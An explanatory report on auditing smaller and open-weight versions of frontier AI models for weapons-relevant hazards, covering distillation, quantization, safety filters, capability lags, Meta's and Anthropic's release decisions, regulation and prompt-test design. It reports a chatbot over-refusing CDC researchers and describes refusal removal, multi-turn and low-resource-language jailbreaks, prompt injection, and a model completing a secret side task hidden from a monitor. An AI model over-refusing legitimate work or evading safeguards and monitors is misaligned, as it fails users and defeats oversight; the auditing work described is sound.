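# Smaller public versions of frontier AI models: auditing them for dangerous information and deciding on release

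## What smaller public versions are and how their safety filters work

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta usually offer a generation of models in several sizes. The strongest model is expensive to run, so much of the public gets a smaller version, which has fewer parameters or costs less to run. Developers often train the smaller version from the strongest one.

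A smaller version may still hold information that would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, so developers add safety filters, which block most requests for such help but not all. An auditor's job is to find out how many hazardous answers (those that would give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm) get through, and what that implies for the release.

The practice of releasing a smaller version first goes back to 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld it for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI instead published a version with 124 million parameters, followed by one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside partners studied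 how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. GPT-2 had no training to decline requests and no filter around it, so the only safeguards were releasing smaller versions first and delaying the larger ones. OpenAI could not stop others from building the model themselves, and in August 2019, before the full release, two graduate students at Brown University published their own replication of the largest version.

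### Three kinds of release

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud provider controls. Users send it text and get text back, but never get a copy of the model. Smaller hosted models include OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, released on the same day in August 2025 as the full GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. If either turns out to give hazardous answers, the company can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model.

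Meta gave up that control with Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, run on their own machine and modify. On 10 August 2026, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced its release under a permissive licence. The model has about 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, a stronger hosted model. One of its download pages, Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, lists 136,783 downloads in a month.

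OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in August 2025 alongside a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI did not present it as a cut-down version of a hosted flagship model. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 20.9 billion parameters for the smaller model, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token (a word or fragment of a word). It runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. According to the card, once the weights are released, a determined attacker can retrain them, and OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access.

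### Distillation and quantization

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its standard form in 2015.

1. Both models process the same passage. At each position each of them assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary (Muse Glimmer's has 202,048), and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
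2. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities, q, lie from the teacher's, p.
3. It nudges the student's parameters in the direction that shrinks the distance and leaves the teacher's alone.
4. It repeats this over a very large body of text.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L = Σ p(w) × log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and training averages L over all positions in the text. Suppose the passage so far is "She poured the tea into a", and the teacher gives "cup" 70%, "mug" 20% and "bowl" 10%, while the student gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is then about 0.085, and it falls to zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Ordinary training would have shown the student only that the next word was "cup", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "mug" was also plausible. Developers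 often divide the scores by a number above one, called the temperature, before computing the probabilities. This flattens the probabilities, so less likely words count for more in the loss.

Muse Glimmer's training used this method at more than one stage. Verdict describes a first phase of distillation on Muse Spark's outputs, with a mix of data similar to the teacher's, and then a middle phase with longer documents and more worked reasoning. According to Business Today, the last phase combined training on example answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs) and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher scores each token. On-policy distillation corrects the student on the kind of text it will produce, including its mistakes.

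Matching a teacher model's probabilities requires access to them, which usually only the developer has. Outsiders can still train a model on the teacher's written answers, a cruder method that also works. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on text from its own much larger model, R1. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in figures that the research organisation Epoch AI compiled; Alibaba's own chat version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 47%.

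Ability passes from teacher to student, but a small model can store fewer facts. The two gpt-oss models show the pattern, although they are not a teacher and student. On a 2025 mathematics competition, with tools, the small one scored 98.7% and the large one 97.9%. On GPQA Diamond, without tools, the small one scored 71.5% and the large one 80.1%. OpenAI attributes the small model's weaker results on knowledge-heavy tests to its size. Tools can make up part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, the gap was 4 points without tools and 1.7 points with them. An auditor should therefore take little reassurance from a small model's failure to memorise a fact if the model can look it up.

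Refusals transfer less reliably than knowledge. The loss compares the two models only on the text that the developer feeds them, so a student learns the teacher's refusals only to the extent that this text includes requests the teacher declines. Distillation on encyclopaedia pages and computer code will transfer chemistry and programming but very little of the tendency to refuse. The student also can't inherit any filter that sits outside the teacher, because such a filter doesn't affect the teacher's probabilities. A hosted teacher may therefore look well protected because of the safeguards around it, while its student would start with much less protection. If a developer removes hazardous material from the student's training text but not the teacher's, the student could in principle still learn some of it from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary biology passages. Meta did not rely on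 distillation to transfer refusals to Muse Glimmer. Its card lists separate safety training, with curated examples of correct behaviour and a reward signal that penalises policy violations.

Quantization, a separate step, lets these models run on ordinary computers by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A parameter normally takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so Muse Glimmer's 29.6 billion need about 59 GB, more than most consumer graphics cards hold. To use four bits instead, software splits the parameters into small blocks, keeps one shared scale for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of the 16 values that four bits can express. The format that OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss takes 4.25 bits per parameter: four for the rounded value and 0.25 for its share of the block's scale.

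The rounding reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Meta offers Muse Glimmer in two builds of roughly 4-bit precision, and reports that the 16.8 GB build loses 1.0% of the original's accuracy and the 19.7 GB build loses 0.2%. Those figures are averages over 15 common benchmarks, so they leave open whether the rounding weakens refusals more than it reduces accuracy.

### Where the safety filters act

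Data filtering comes first. Before training, the developer uses software to find and remove hazardous documents from the text collection, so that the model never learns what they contain. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, with particular attention to biosecurity. If the developer later finds that the filter missed something, it has to train the model further or retrain it from scratch.

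Refusal training changes the model's weights. After the model has learned to write, the developer trains it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests. OpenAI used a version called deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread across billions of parameters, so the developer has no single part to inspect and certify.

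A classifier is a separate model, often a small one, that checks the user's request, the main model's answer, or both, and blocks what it flags as hazardous. On a hosted service, a request can pass through one classifier before it reaches the main model, and the answer through another before the user receives it. The developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, so classifiers are the easiest filter to repair. They also work alongside measures that are not filters, such as logging suspicious requests and banning accounts.

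All of this changes once someone downloads the weights.

| Safety filter | Where it acts | On a hosted model | After download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | On the training data | In force | Survives, though further training or outside documents can put knowledge back |
| Refusal training | In the weights | In force | Arrives with the weights, but anyone who holds them can remove it |
| Classifiers | Around the model | In force, and the developer can update them | Lost, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |

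The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, makes the same distinction in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Monitoring, classifiers and bans depend on control over access, and anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, safeguards barely hindered its work. Removing refusals is also common. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the usual name for models with their refusals removed.

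Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is true of classifiers, and close to true of refusal training against anyone willing to make an effort. The claim is too strong for data filtering, because nobody can restore knowledge that the model never acquired. Anyone who wanted the model to have it would need to obtain the material and train the model on it.

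Developers concede much of this in their own documents. Meta recommends deploying Muse Glimmer inside a larger system with additional guardrails, and OpenAI warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match those built into its hosted products. This advice is sensible for a company building a customer-service tool, but a person who wants a hazardous answer will ignore it.

### How far small and open models trail the frontier

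A smaller version of a frontier model can still be dangerous, because its potential for harm depends on what it can do, whatever its rank on the day of release. The strongest models improve quickly, so a smaller version may have dangerous abilities that only the strongest models had before.

Smaller models that developers host themselves already score close to larger ones on general benchmarks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini 145.6. GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released seven months after GPT-5, scores 148.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 143.1, against 143.4 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model from five months earlier. Differences this small are well within the index's margin of error. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic switched on its stricter protections against help with chemical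 and biological weapons. Similar scores on general benchmarks are a good reason to check whether a smaller model has similar weapons-relevant knowledge, though they don't establish that it does.

Epoch AI measured open-weight models of any size as lagging an average of four months behind the best closed models from January 2026, or 8 points on the index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its October 2025 estimate as around three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The gap may soon grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese developers if American export controls and new defences against distillation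 continue to slow them. That forecast depends on models nobody has seen yet, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

The lag looks a little longer on hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one from just under seven months earlier on a simulated attack against a company network. The network result rests on only a few simulations, and AISI treats it as the weaker evidence. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the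 successor to GLM-5.2.

Many of those models are far too big for a home computer. For models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months in August 2025. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on a ranking by users' preferences. Epoch cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

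Epoch has not updated that estimate, but a rough check gives a lag of nine or ten months, which is inside the old range. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, is small enough for the larger of the two cards that Epoch considered, and Meta lists its score on GPQA Diamond as 85.7%. The best closed models in Epoch's data reached 85% in June 2025 and 87% in July 2025. This comparison uses only one test, on which top models are already near the maximum score, and the scores come from different sources.

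The hardware limit has also risen. Epoch estimated that a 24 GB card could hold only about 27 billion parameters at 4-bit precision, because a model also needs working memory for the conversation. Muse Glimmer is larger than that but runs on such a card because Meta designed it to need much less working memory.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that if a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model may have it by the summer, and a model that runs on a desktop machine by about the following winter, both without a classifier to block its use. But none of the figures measures biology or chemistry, and AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results. The lag in those fields could well be longer, because knowledge of pathogens depends heavily on stored facts, which small models retain least well. Meta rated Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk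 as moderate or lower based on direct tests of the model.

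## Whether a smaller version needs its own tests

For hacking and loss of control (a model acting outside human control), Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's ratings from those of the stronger Muse Spark instead of testing Glimmer directly. Before writing any test prompts, an auditor has to decide for each kind of harm whether to infer the rating or test the smaller model. Relying on the larger model's results is quick and sometimes sound, but it goes wrong when the smaller version differs in something other than strength, as smaller versions usually do.

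### Why a developer might rely on the larger model

The argument for reliance is that a weaker model should be no more dangerous than a stronger one that has already passed. That follows only under three conditions:

1. The larger model's risk is acceptable on ability alone, before counting any filters that the smaller version may lack.
2. The smaller version is no better than the larger one at any task that matters for the harm in question.
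3. Nothing else about the smaller version makes harm more likely, such as weaker refusals or wider access.

When all of these hold, fresh tests add little, and they can be expensive. Some of the most informative tests need experts to probe the model at length, or novices to attempt a task with and without its help. Tests that modify the weights need a lot of computing power, which makes them especially hard to run across the thousands of open models in circulation, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Nobody will run a human trial on every quantized copy of every model, so auditors will always rely partly on earlier results.

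The second condition is also cheap to check, because automated question sets can compare two models quickly. The other two cause more trouble.

### Where the argument breaks

In a hypothetical example, a hosted model gives a hazardous answer to one in 10,000 hazardous prompts, because classifiers block most of the hazardous answers that its refusal training fails to prevent. A smaller open-weight version, with no classifiers, gives a hazardous answer to one in 50, or 200 times as many for the same number of prompts. Even if each answer is half as useful to an attacker, the smaller version provides 100 times as much help.

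This arithmetic assumes that the smaller model's answers help at all. Below some level of ability they don't, and the failure rate no longer matters. That is the best reason to test ability first, and to test it on the smaller model itself.

A smaller model can match a larger one's overall rate of harmless responses and still need its own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a harmless-response rate of 99.38% on single requests that broke its usage policy, against 99.29% for the larger Sonnet 4.5, a difference within the margin of error. But Haiku 4.5 did differ from other models, mainly on scientific topics such as biological and radiological weapons, where it occasionally gave a high-level answer when its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, had refused outright. Anthropic judged the information nowhere near detailed enough to be harmful, and said it was working on the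 problem. An auditor who had relied on Sonnet 4.5's overall rate would have missed this pattern.

Resistance to manipulation can differ more. In its October 2026 model report, Anthropic (2026) gives results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against the large Claude Opus 5.5. Prompt injection isn't the same as a request for weapons information, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a smaller model has the larger one's defences.

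Specialised training can break the second condition, because a small model trained intensively for one job may beat a larger model at that job while trailing it everywhere else. Later training by other people adds to the uncertainty. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the damage. The paper treats size as a rough proxy for ability and no longer a perfect measure of risk.

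Releasing the weights publicly violates the third condition. If the larger model's rating depends on classifiers and monitoring, an auditor can infer almost nothing from it about the open version.

### How Meta reached Muse Glimmer's ratings

Meta's safety framework did not require an assessment of Muse Glimmer. The framework covers "Frontier AI", and Meta considers Muse Glimmer outside that definition because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", according to the model card on Hugging Face. Meta rated the model "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, for cyber risk and for loss of control, and marked the last two ratings "inferred".

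The same inference would not have worked for chemistry and biology. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the larger model's chemical and biological ability as "likely reaching" high risk before safeguards. Meta added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of possible threat actors, and judged the residual risk with all safeguards in place to be moderate or lower. Most of those safeguards would not apply to Muse Glimmer's released weights, so Meta needed evidence about the smaller model's own ability.

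It tested Muse Glimmer alongside other open-weight models on question sets about scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and Muse Spark's come from the April report. Gemma 4 31B is about the same size as Muse Glimmer, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
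| MBCT (molecular biology) | 54.4 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 55.7 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 49.7 | 37.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| WMDP biology (multiple choice) | 88.4 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| WMDP chemistry (multiple choice) | 85.6 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 87.3 | 80.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 |

Muse Glimmer trails Muse Spark on every test, by 2 to 13 points. The gap is widest on molecular biology and virology troubleshooting. It is narrowest on the multiple-choice biology test, where every model in the table scores above 85% and the test barely distinguishes between them.

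Meta drew its conclusion mainly from the other two columns. Muse Glimmer is roughly level with open models of its size and below larger ones, so Meta considers it "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is a fair argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what available models and other sources already pose, but it doesn't show that the model's ability is low. Being weaker than Kimi K3 is a rather undemanding standard, because Kimi K3 beats Muse Spark on three of the six tests and Meta could not rule out high risk for Muse Spark.

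Meta also ran a private set of tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, and again rated Muse Glimmer moderate or lower. These tests are probably the most relevant to the release decision, but the card gives only the rating. Scores from this set that Meta published in April show Muse Spark at 50.0% on biological threats and an unnamed open-weight model at 56.3%. Without Muse Glimmer's scores, an outside auditor can't tell how far below those two models it falls.

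The cyber inference has better support than the word "inferred" suggests. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while Anthropic had reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly the same set. Muse Spark also solved none of ten longer attack scenarios. Meta based the rating chiefly on how far the model fell short of the ability needed to automate serious attacks, and a weaker model would fall further short. But Meta also counted Muse Spark's refusals in its favour and described its monitoring for cyber misuse as "an additional compensating control", which is absent when a model runs on someone's own computer.

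Specialisation is another reason to test a smaller version separately. Meta built Muse Glimmer for autonomous work, including coding, and it scores 76.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. "Broadly weaker" describes the average across many tasks, but hacking draws on the skills that Meta trained hardest. The published card has no hacking benchmark for the model. Running Cybench would have taken few resources and tested the reasonable guess that the model is weaker at hacking too.

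For loss of control, a smaller model's bad tendencies may not shrink along with its abilities. In one test of harmful behaviour under pressure, Muse Spark misbehaved in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta based its rating of Muse Spark on the model lacking the combination of abilities and tendencies that would make it dangerous. A smaller version with the same tendencies and less ability would also lack that combination, so for now the rating can carry over. It could not carry over for a future pair of models in which limited ability no longer provided the safety margin.

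### Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5

Anthropic chose to run new tests on Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. At the time, it released models under AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter protections at each higher level. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make, obtain and use biological weapons. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had ASL-3 protections. Anthropic set out to show that Haiku 4.5 didn't need them by comparing it with Sonnet 4, an older model released under the less strict ASL-2.

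These are the main biological results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SeqQA (genetic sequences) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning Scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| FigQA (reading scientific figures) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

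Haiku 4.5 was mostly a little weaker than Sonnet 4, but on the first long virology task it scored closer to Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model that scored 0.85, than to Sonnet 4. Anthropic attributed this result to the sequence-design half of the task. It concluded that Haiku 4.5 wasn't reliably good at this work, because the model scored only 0.19 on the corresponding half of the second task. That explanation is plausible, though it rests on two tasks with sharply different results. On a test of evading DNA suppliers' order screening, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 on the hardest criterion, higher than the larger Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.42.

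Taking all the results together, Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says the model was released under a lighter standard because it posed "only limited risks" in producing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons section of the system card reports only biological tests, all of them automated. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants and no expert probing, and it did no pre-release testing with government partners because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. It did strengthen the evidence by testing several versions from the training process, including some trained to be helpful without refusing, and reporting the version that scored highest on most tests. This helps because refusals can make a capable model look ignorant.

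I would call the result a reasonable ruling on thin evidence.

 Three of the five tests pointed clearly the right way, the other two needed explaining, and no human participants checked the explanation.

By September 2026, Anthropic had replaced the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 with two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it would be a substantial help to a person with only basic technical training who wanted to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 concerns help with new types. Anthropic ran three automated tests related to CB-1 on Sonnet 5.5, the cheaper companion to Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5, so Anthropic treats it as a CB-1 model. For CB-2, Anthropic relied largely on its finding that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach the threshold, since Sonnet 5.5 is weaker on most tests.

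Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5's ability to help with new weapons to be similar to or below that of the earlier Opus 5, and well below that of Opus 5.5. It therefore gave Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, including automated filters, but not the broader restrictions on biology research that it applies to Opus 5.5. This is a sensible way to use larger models' results, because Anthropic measured the smaller model's abilities before deciding which safeguards to reuse.

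A smaller model can be weaker than a larger one on most tasks and still beat it on some. Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it is a much smaller model. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2 because it struggled with longer research tasks and with using those predictions to design new sequences. But an auditor who relies on a larger model's results needs to examine each exception, since a single one involving a dangerous capability would mean those results no longer show that the smaller model is safe.

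Haiku 5.5 also shows that an older model's test result can be out of date within a year. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as a CB-1 model, with the same protections as Opus 5, though it had cleared Haiku 4.5 for the lighter standard only a year earlier. Relying on the older result would have left the new model with too little protection. Anthropic also tested Haiku 5.5's tendency to misbehave, reasoning that a less capable model can still pose that kind of risk. In one test, with its reasoning hidden from an automated monitor, Haiku 5.5 completed a secret side task 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. The smaller model was safer on this test partly because it often declined to try, which nobody could have inferred from its ability scores.

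### How rarely open-weight developers run suitable tests

Tests of an open-weight model need to cover what other people might do to it after release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) wrote *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* for the research organisation RAND. They argued that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They proposed four "proportional evaluation" practices and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

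The missing practices probably include the most important test for a smaller open version, which is an analysis of the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawing on the RAND work, concludes that a worst-case assessment must include this analysis and that it is uncommon. It is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously, so the shortfall reflects immature methods as well as neglect.

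Some of the other 36 developers or families may have had tests that were never made public, which an outside review could miss. This makes little practical difference to an auditor, because a small open model is often called "weaker than" another open model that nobody has publicly tested in its worst case either.

### What the rules require of a smaller version

Most of the legal duties depend on how much computing went into training, so a smaller version can fall outside them even when its parent is covered. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is:

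operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Muse Glimmer, with 29.6 billion parameters, would reach the threshold at about 56 trillion training tokens. NVIDIA (2026), which also hosts the model, lists the size of the model's text training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't calculate whether it reached the threshold. Distillation makes the calculation harder still, because the Act's recitals count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which would include text a teacher model generates for its student, but don't mention the computing used to train the teacher. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

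Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

For models with systemic risk, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice formally allows a developer to rely on another model's assessment. The developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. Broadly, the developer must foresee no materially different route to harm; the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences; and there must be no known difference in abilities, tendencies, access or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. The developer then does not need independent external evaluators for that risk.

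These conditions are close to those logically needed to rely on another model's tests, and they would exclude the Muse models. Muse Glimmer scores below Muse Spark on all six tests, but opening the weights changes both access and safeguards. The Code wouldn't have bound Meta anyway, since the company declined to sign it in July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so it emphasizes documentation, pre-release safeguards and warnings to downstream users.

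California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A model of Muse Glimmer's size would need more than 560 trillion training tokens to reach it. The law counts the original training run together with later modifications to the same model, so a quantized or fine-tuned copy of a frontier model would appear to stay covered, while a student model trained from scratch by distillation would usually not be covered.

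New York's legislature tried to close that gap. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's definition has no distillation clause, so New York's amended act may not cover distilled models either. Developers can check the definition in the amended statute, since descriptions of the 2025 bill may be out of date.

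The United States has a voluntary federal safety review for AI models. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, including Meta's. A small open version of a frontier model may therefore reach the public without any legal duty to test it for weapons-related ability, which makes the auditor's scope more important.

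### Setting the scope

An auditor can settle the following points in writing before testing starts.

**Harm domains**

- List chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber and loss-of-control risks separately, and mark each one as measured, inferred or not assessed. A single "weapons" rating can hide the fact that only biology was tested.
- For each inferred rating, record whether the larger model's rating applied before or after safeguards. If it applied only after them, test the smaller version afresh.
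- Look for tasks on which the smaller version beats the larger one, and test the related harms directly.

**Exact configurations**

- Test every version that the public will get. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, an omission discussed on the forum LessWrong under *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*.
- For a release like Muse Glimmer, include the full-precision weights and both 4-bit builds, and measure refusals on each.
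- Use the highest reasoning setting and any tools that users can attach. Meta's general benchmark scores for Muse Glimmer are for "high" reasoning, and the model also offers "xhigh".
- Measure ability on a version that doesn't refuse, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5. For open weights, add a version that the auditor has fine-tuned for the worst case.
- For a hosted model, test the complete service with its classifiers on, as well as the model alone.

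**Comparison models**

- Include the larger model, to check whether the smaller one really is weaker in each domain.
- Include a model whose risk the developer has already accepted under the same safeguards, as Sonnet 4 was for Haiku 4.5.
- Include the strongest open-weight models already available, to estimate marginal risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared their fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with both open and closed models.
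- Decide in advance which scores would trigger expert probing or human trials, so that nobody has to explain away an awkward result after seeing it.

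## Testing with hazardous prompts and reading the failure rate

The auditor sends the model a set of hazardous prompts and grades the answers. The failure rate is the share of prompts that get a hazardous answer. The same model can score close to zero on one set of prompts and close to 100% on another, so the rate means little unless the auditor also explains where the prompts came from, how many there were and how hard the testers tried to get hazardous answers.

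### Building the prompt set

The auditor starts by splitting each harm domain into narrower topics, because a model may refuse questions about one stage of biological weapons work while answering questions about another. Separate failure rates for each topic also reveal weak spots that an average would hide, such as the change in Haiku 4.5's answers about biological and radiological weapons.

Each topic needs both direct and disguised requests. A disguised request might present the question as fiction or professional research, or it might include a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. It helps to write both versions from the same question, because the difference between their failure rates then shows the effect of the disguise.

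Some weaknesses appear only over a whole conversation, so a test made up only of single questions will miss them. ASIS International's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a project by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, whose researchers posed as users interested in committing violence. They tested ten chatbots on scenarios modelled on real American and European attacks, dropping clues about their intentions along the way. This checks whether a model connects an ordinary-looking question with what the user said earlier. The Next Web reports that Cisco researchers gradually steered conversations towards biological weapons and got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Across 15 models, their success rate ranged from 8% to 88%. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has some interest in alarming results.

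The failure rate also depends on the language of the prompt, because developers do most of their safety training in a few major languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the English originals, but with 79% of the requests when the researchers could try each one in several of those languages. Newer models may well do better, but an auditor should check.

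A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero but be useless. To measure over-refusal, the set also needs harmless prompts that resemble hazardous ones, such as a question about how vaccine factories grow viruses. The Next Web reports one such case, in which Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Malicious users are rare, so even a small error rate affects many honest ones. If one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 1,000 legitimate questions for every dangerous one it receives.

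The auditor then sends each prompt several times, since models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Repeats add less information than new prompts do, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. Survey statisticians correct for this with a simple formula:

effective number of trials = total trials / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here k is the number of repeats per prompt, and ρ measures how strongly answers to the same prompt agree, from 0 (no more than answers to different prompts) to 1 (always the same result). With 250 prompts, ten repeats and a ρ of 0.5, the 2,500 answers carry about as much information as 455 independent ones.

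Finally, the auditor has to set the pass mark before seeing any results. A model that gives a hazardous answer to one prompt in ten has a 12% chance of giving none in a test of 20 prompts. If the developer may repeat the test until the model passes, the chance of a clean result within five rounds is 48%. If the developer trains the model on the prompts it failed, retesting it on those prompts shows only that it learned them, so the auditor should hold back a fresh set.

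A test that allows no hazardous answers can fail a model that meets the required standard. Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and so requires 3,000 trials with no hazardous answer. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times safer than required, would still fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing one hazardous answer in about 4,750 trials gives the same confidence and fails the safer model only 8% of the time. The extra trials are usually worth running, because if good models often fail, everyone is under pressure to explain the failures away.

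### Public test sets

Several research groups have published prompt sets that an auditor can start from. The sets differ as much in scoring as in content.

| Test set | What it contains | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues, 2024) | 313 harmful questions in six categories, from fraud to violence | A grading model gives refusals zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are |
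| FORTRESS (Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) | 500 disguised requests on weapons, terrorism and crime, each with a harmless counterpart | Grading models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions written for each request; refusals of the harmless counterparts count as over-refusal |
| XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) | 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones | Graders sort answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal |

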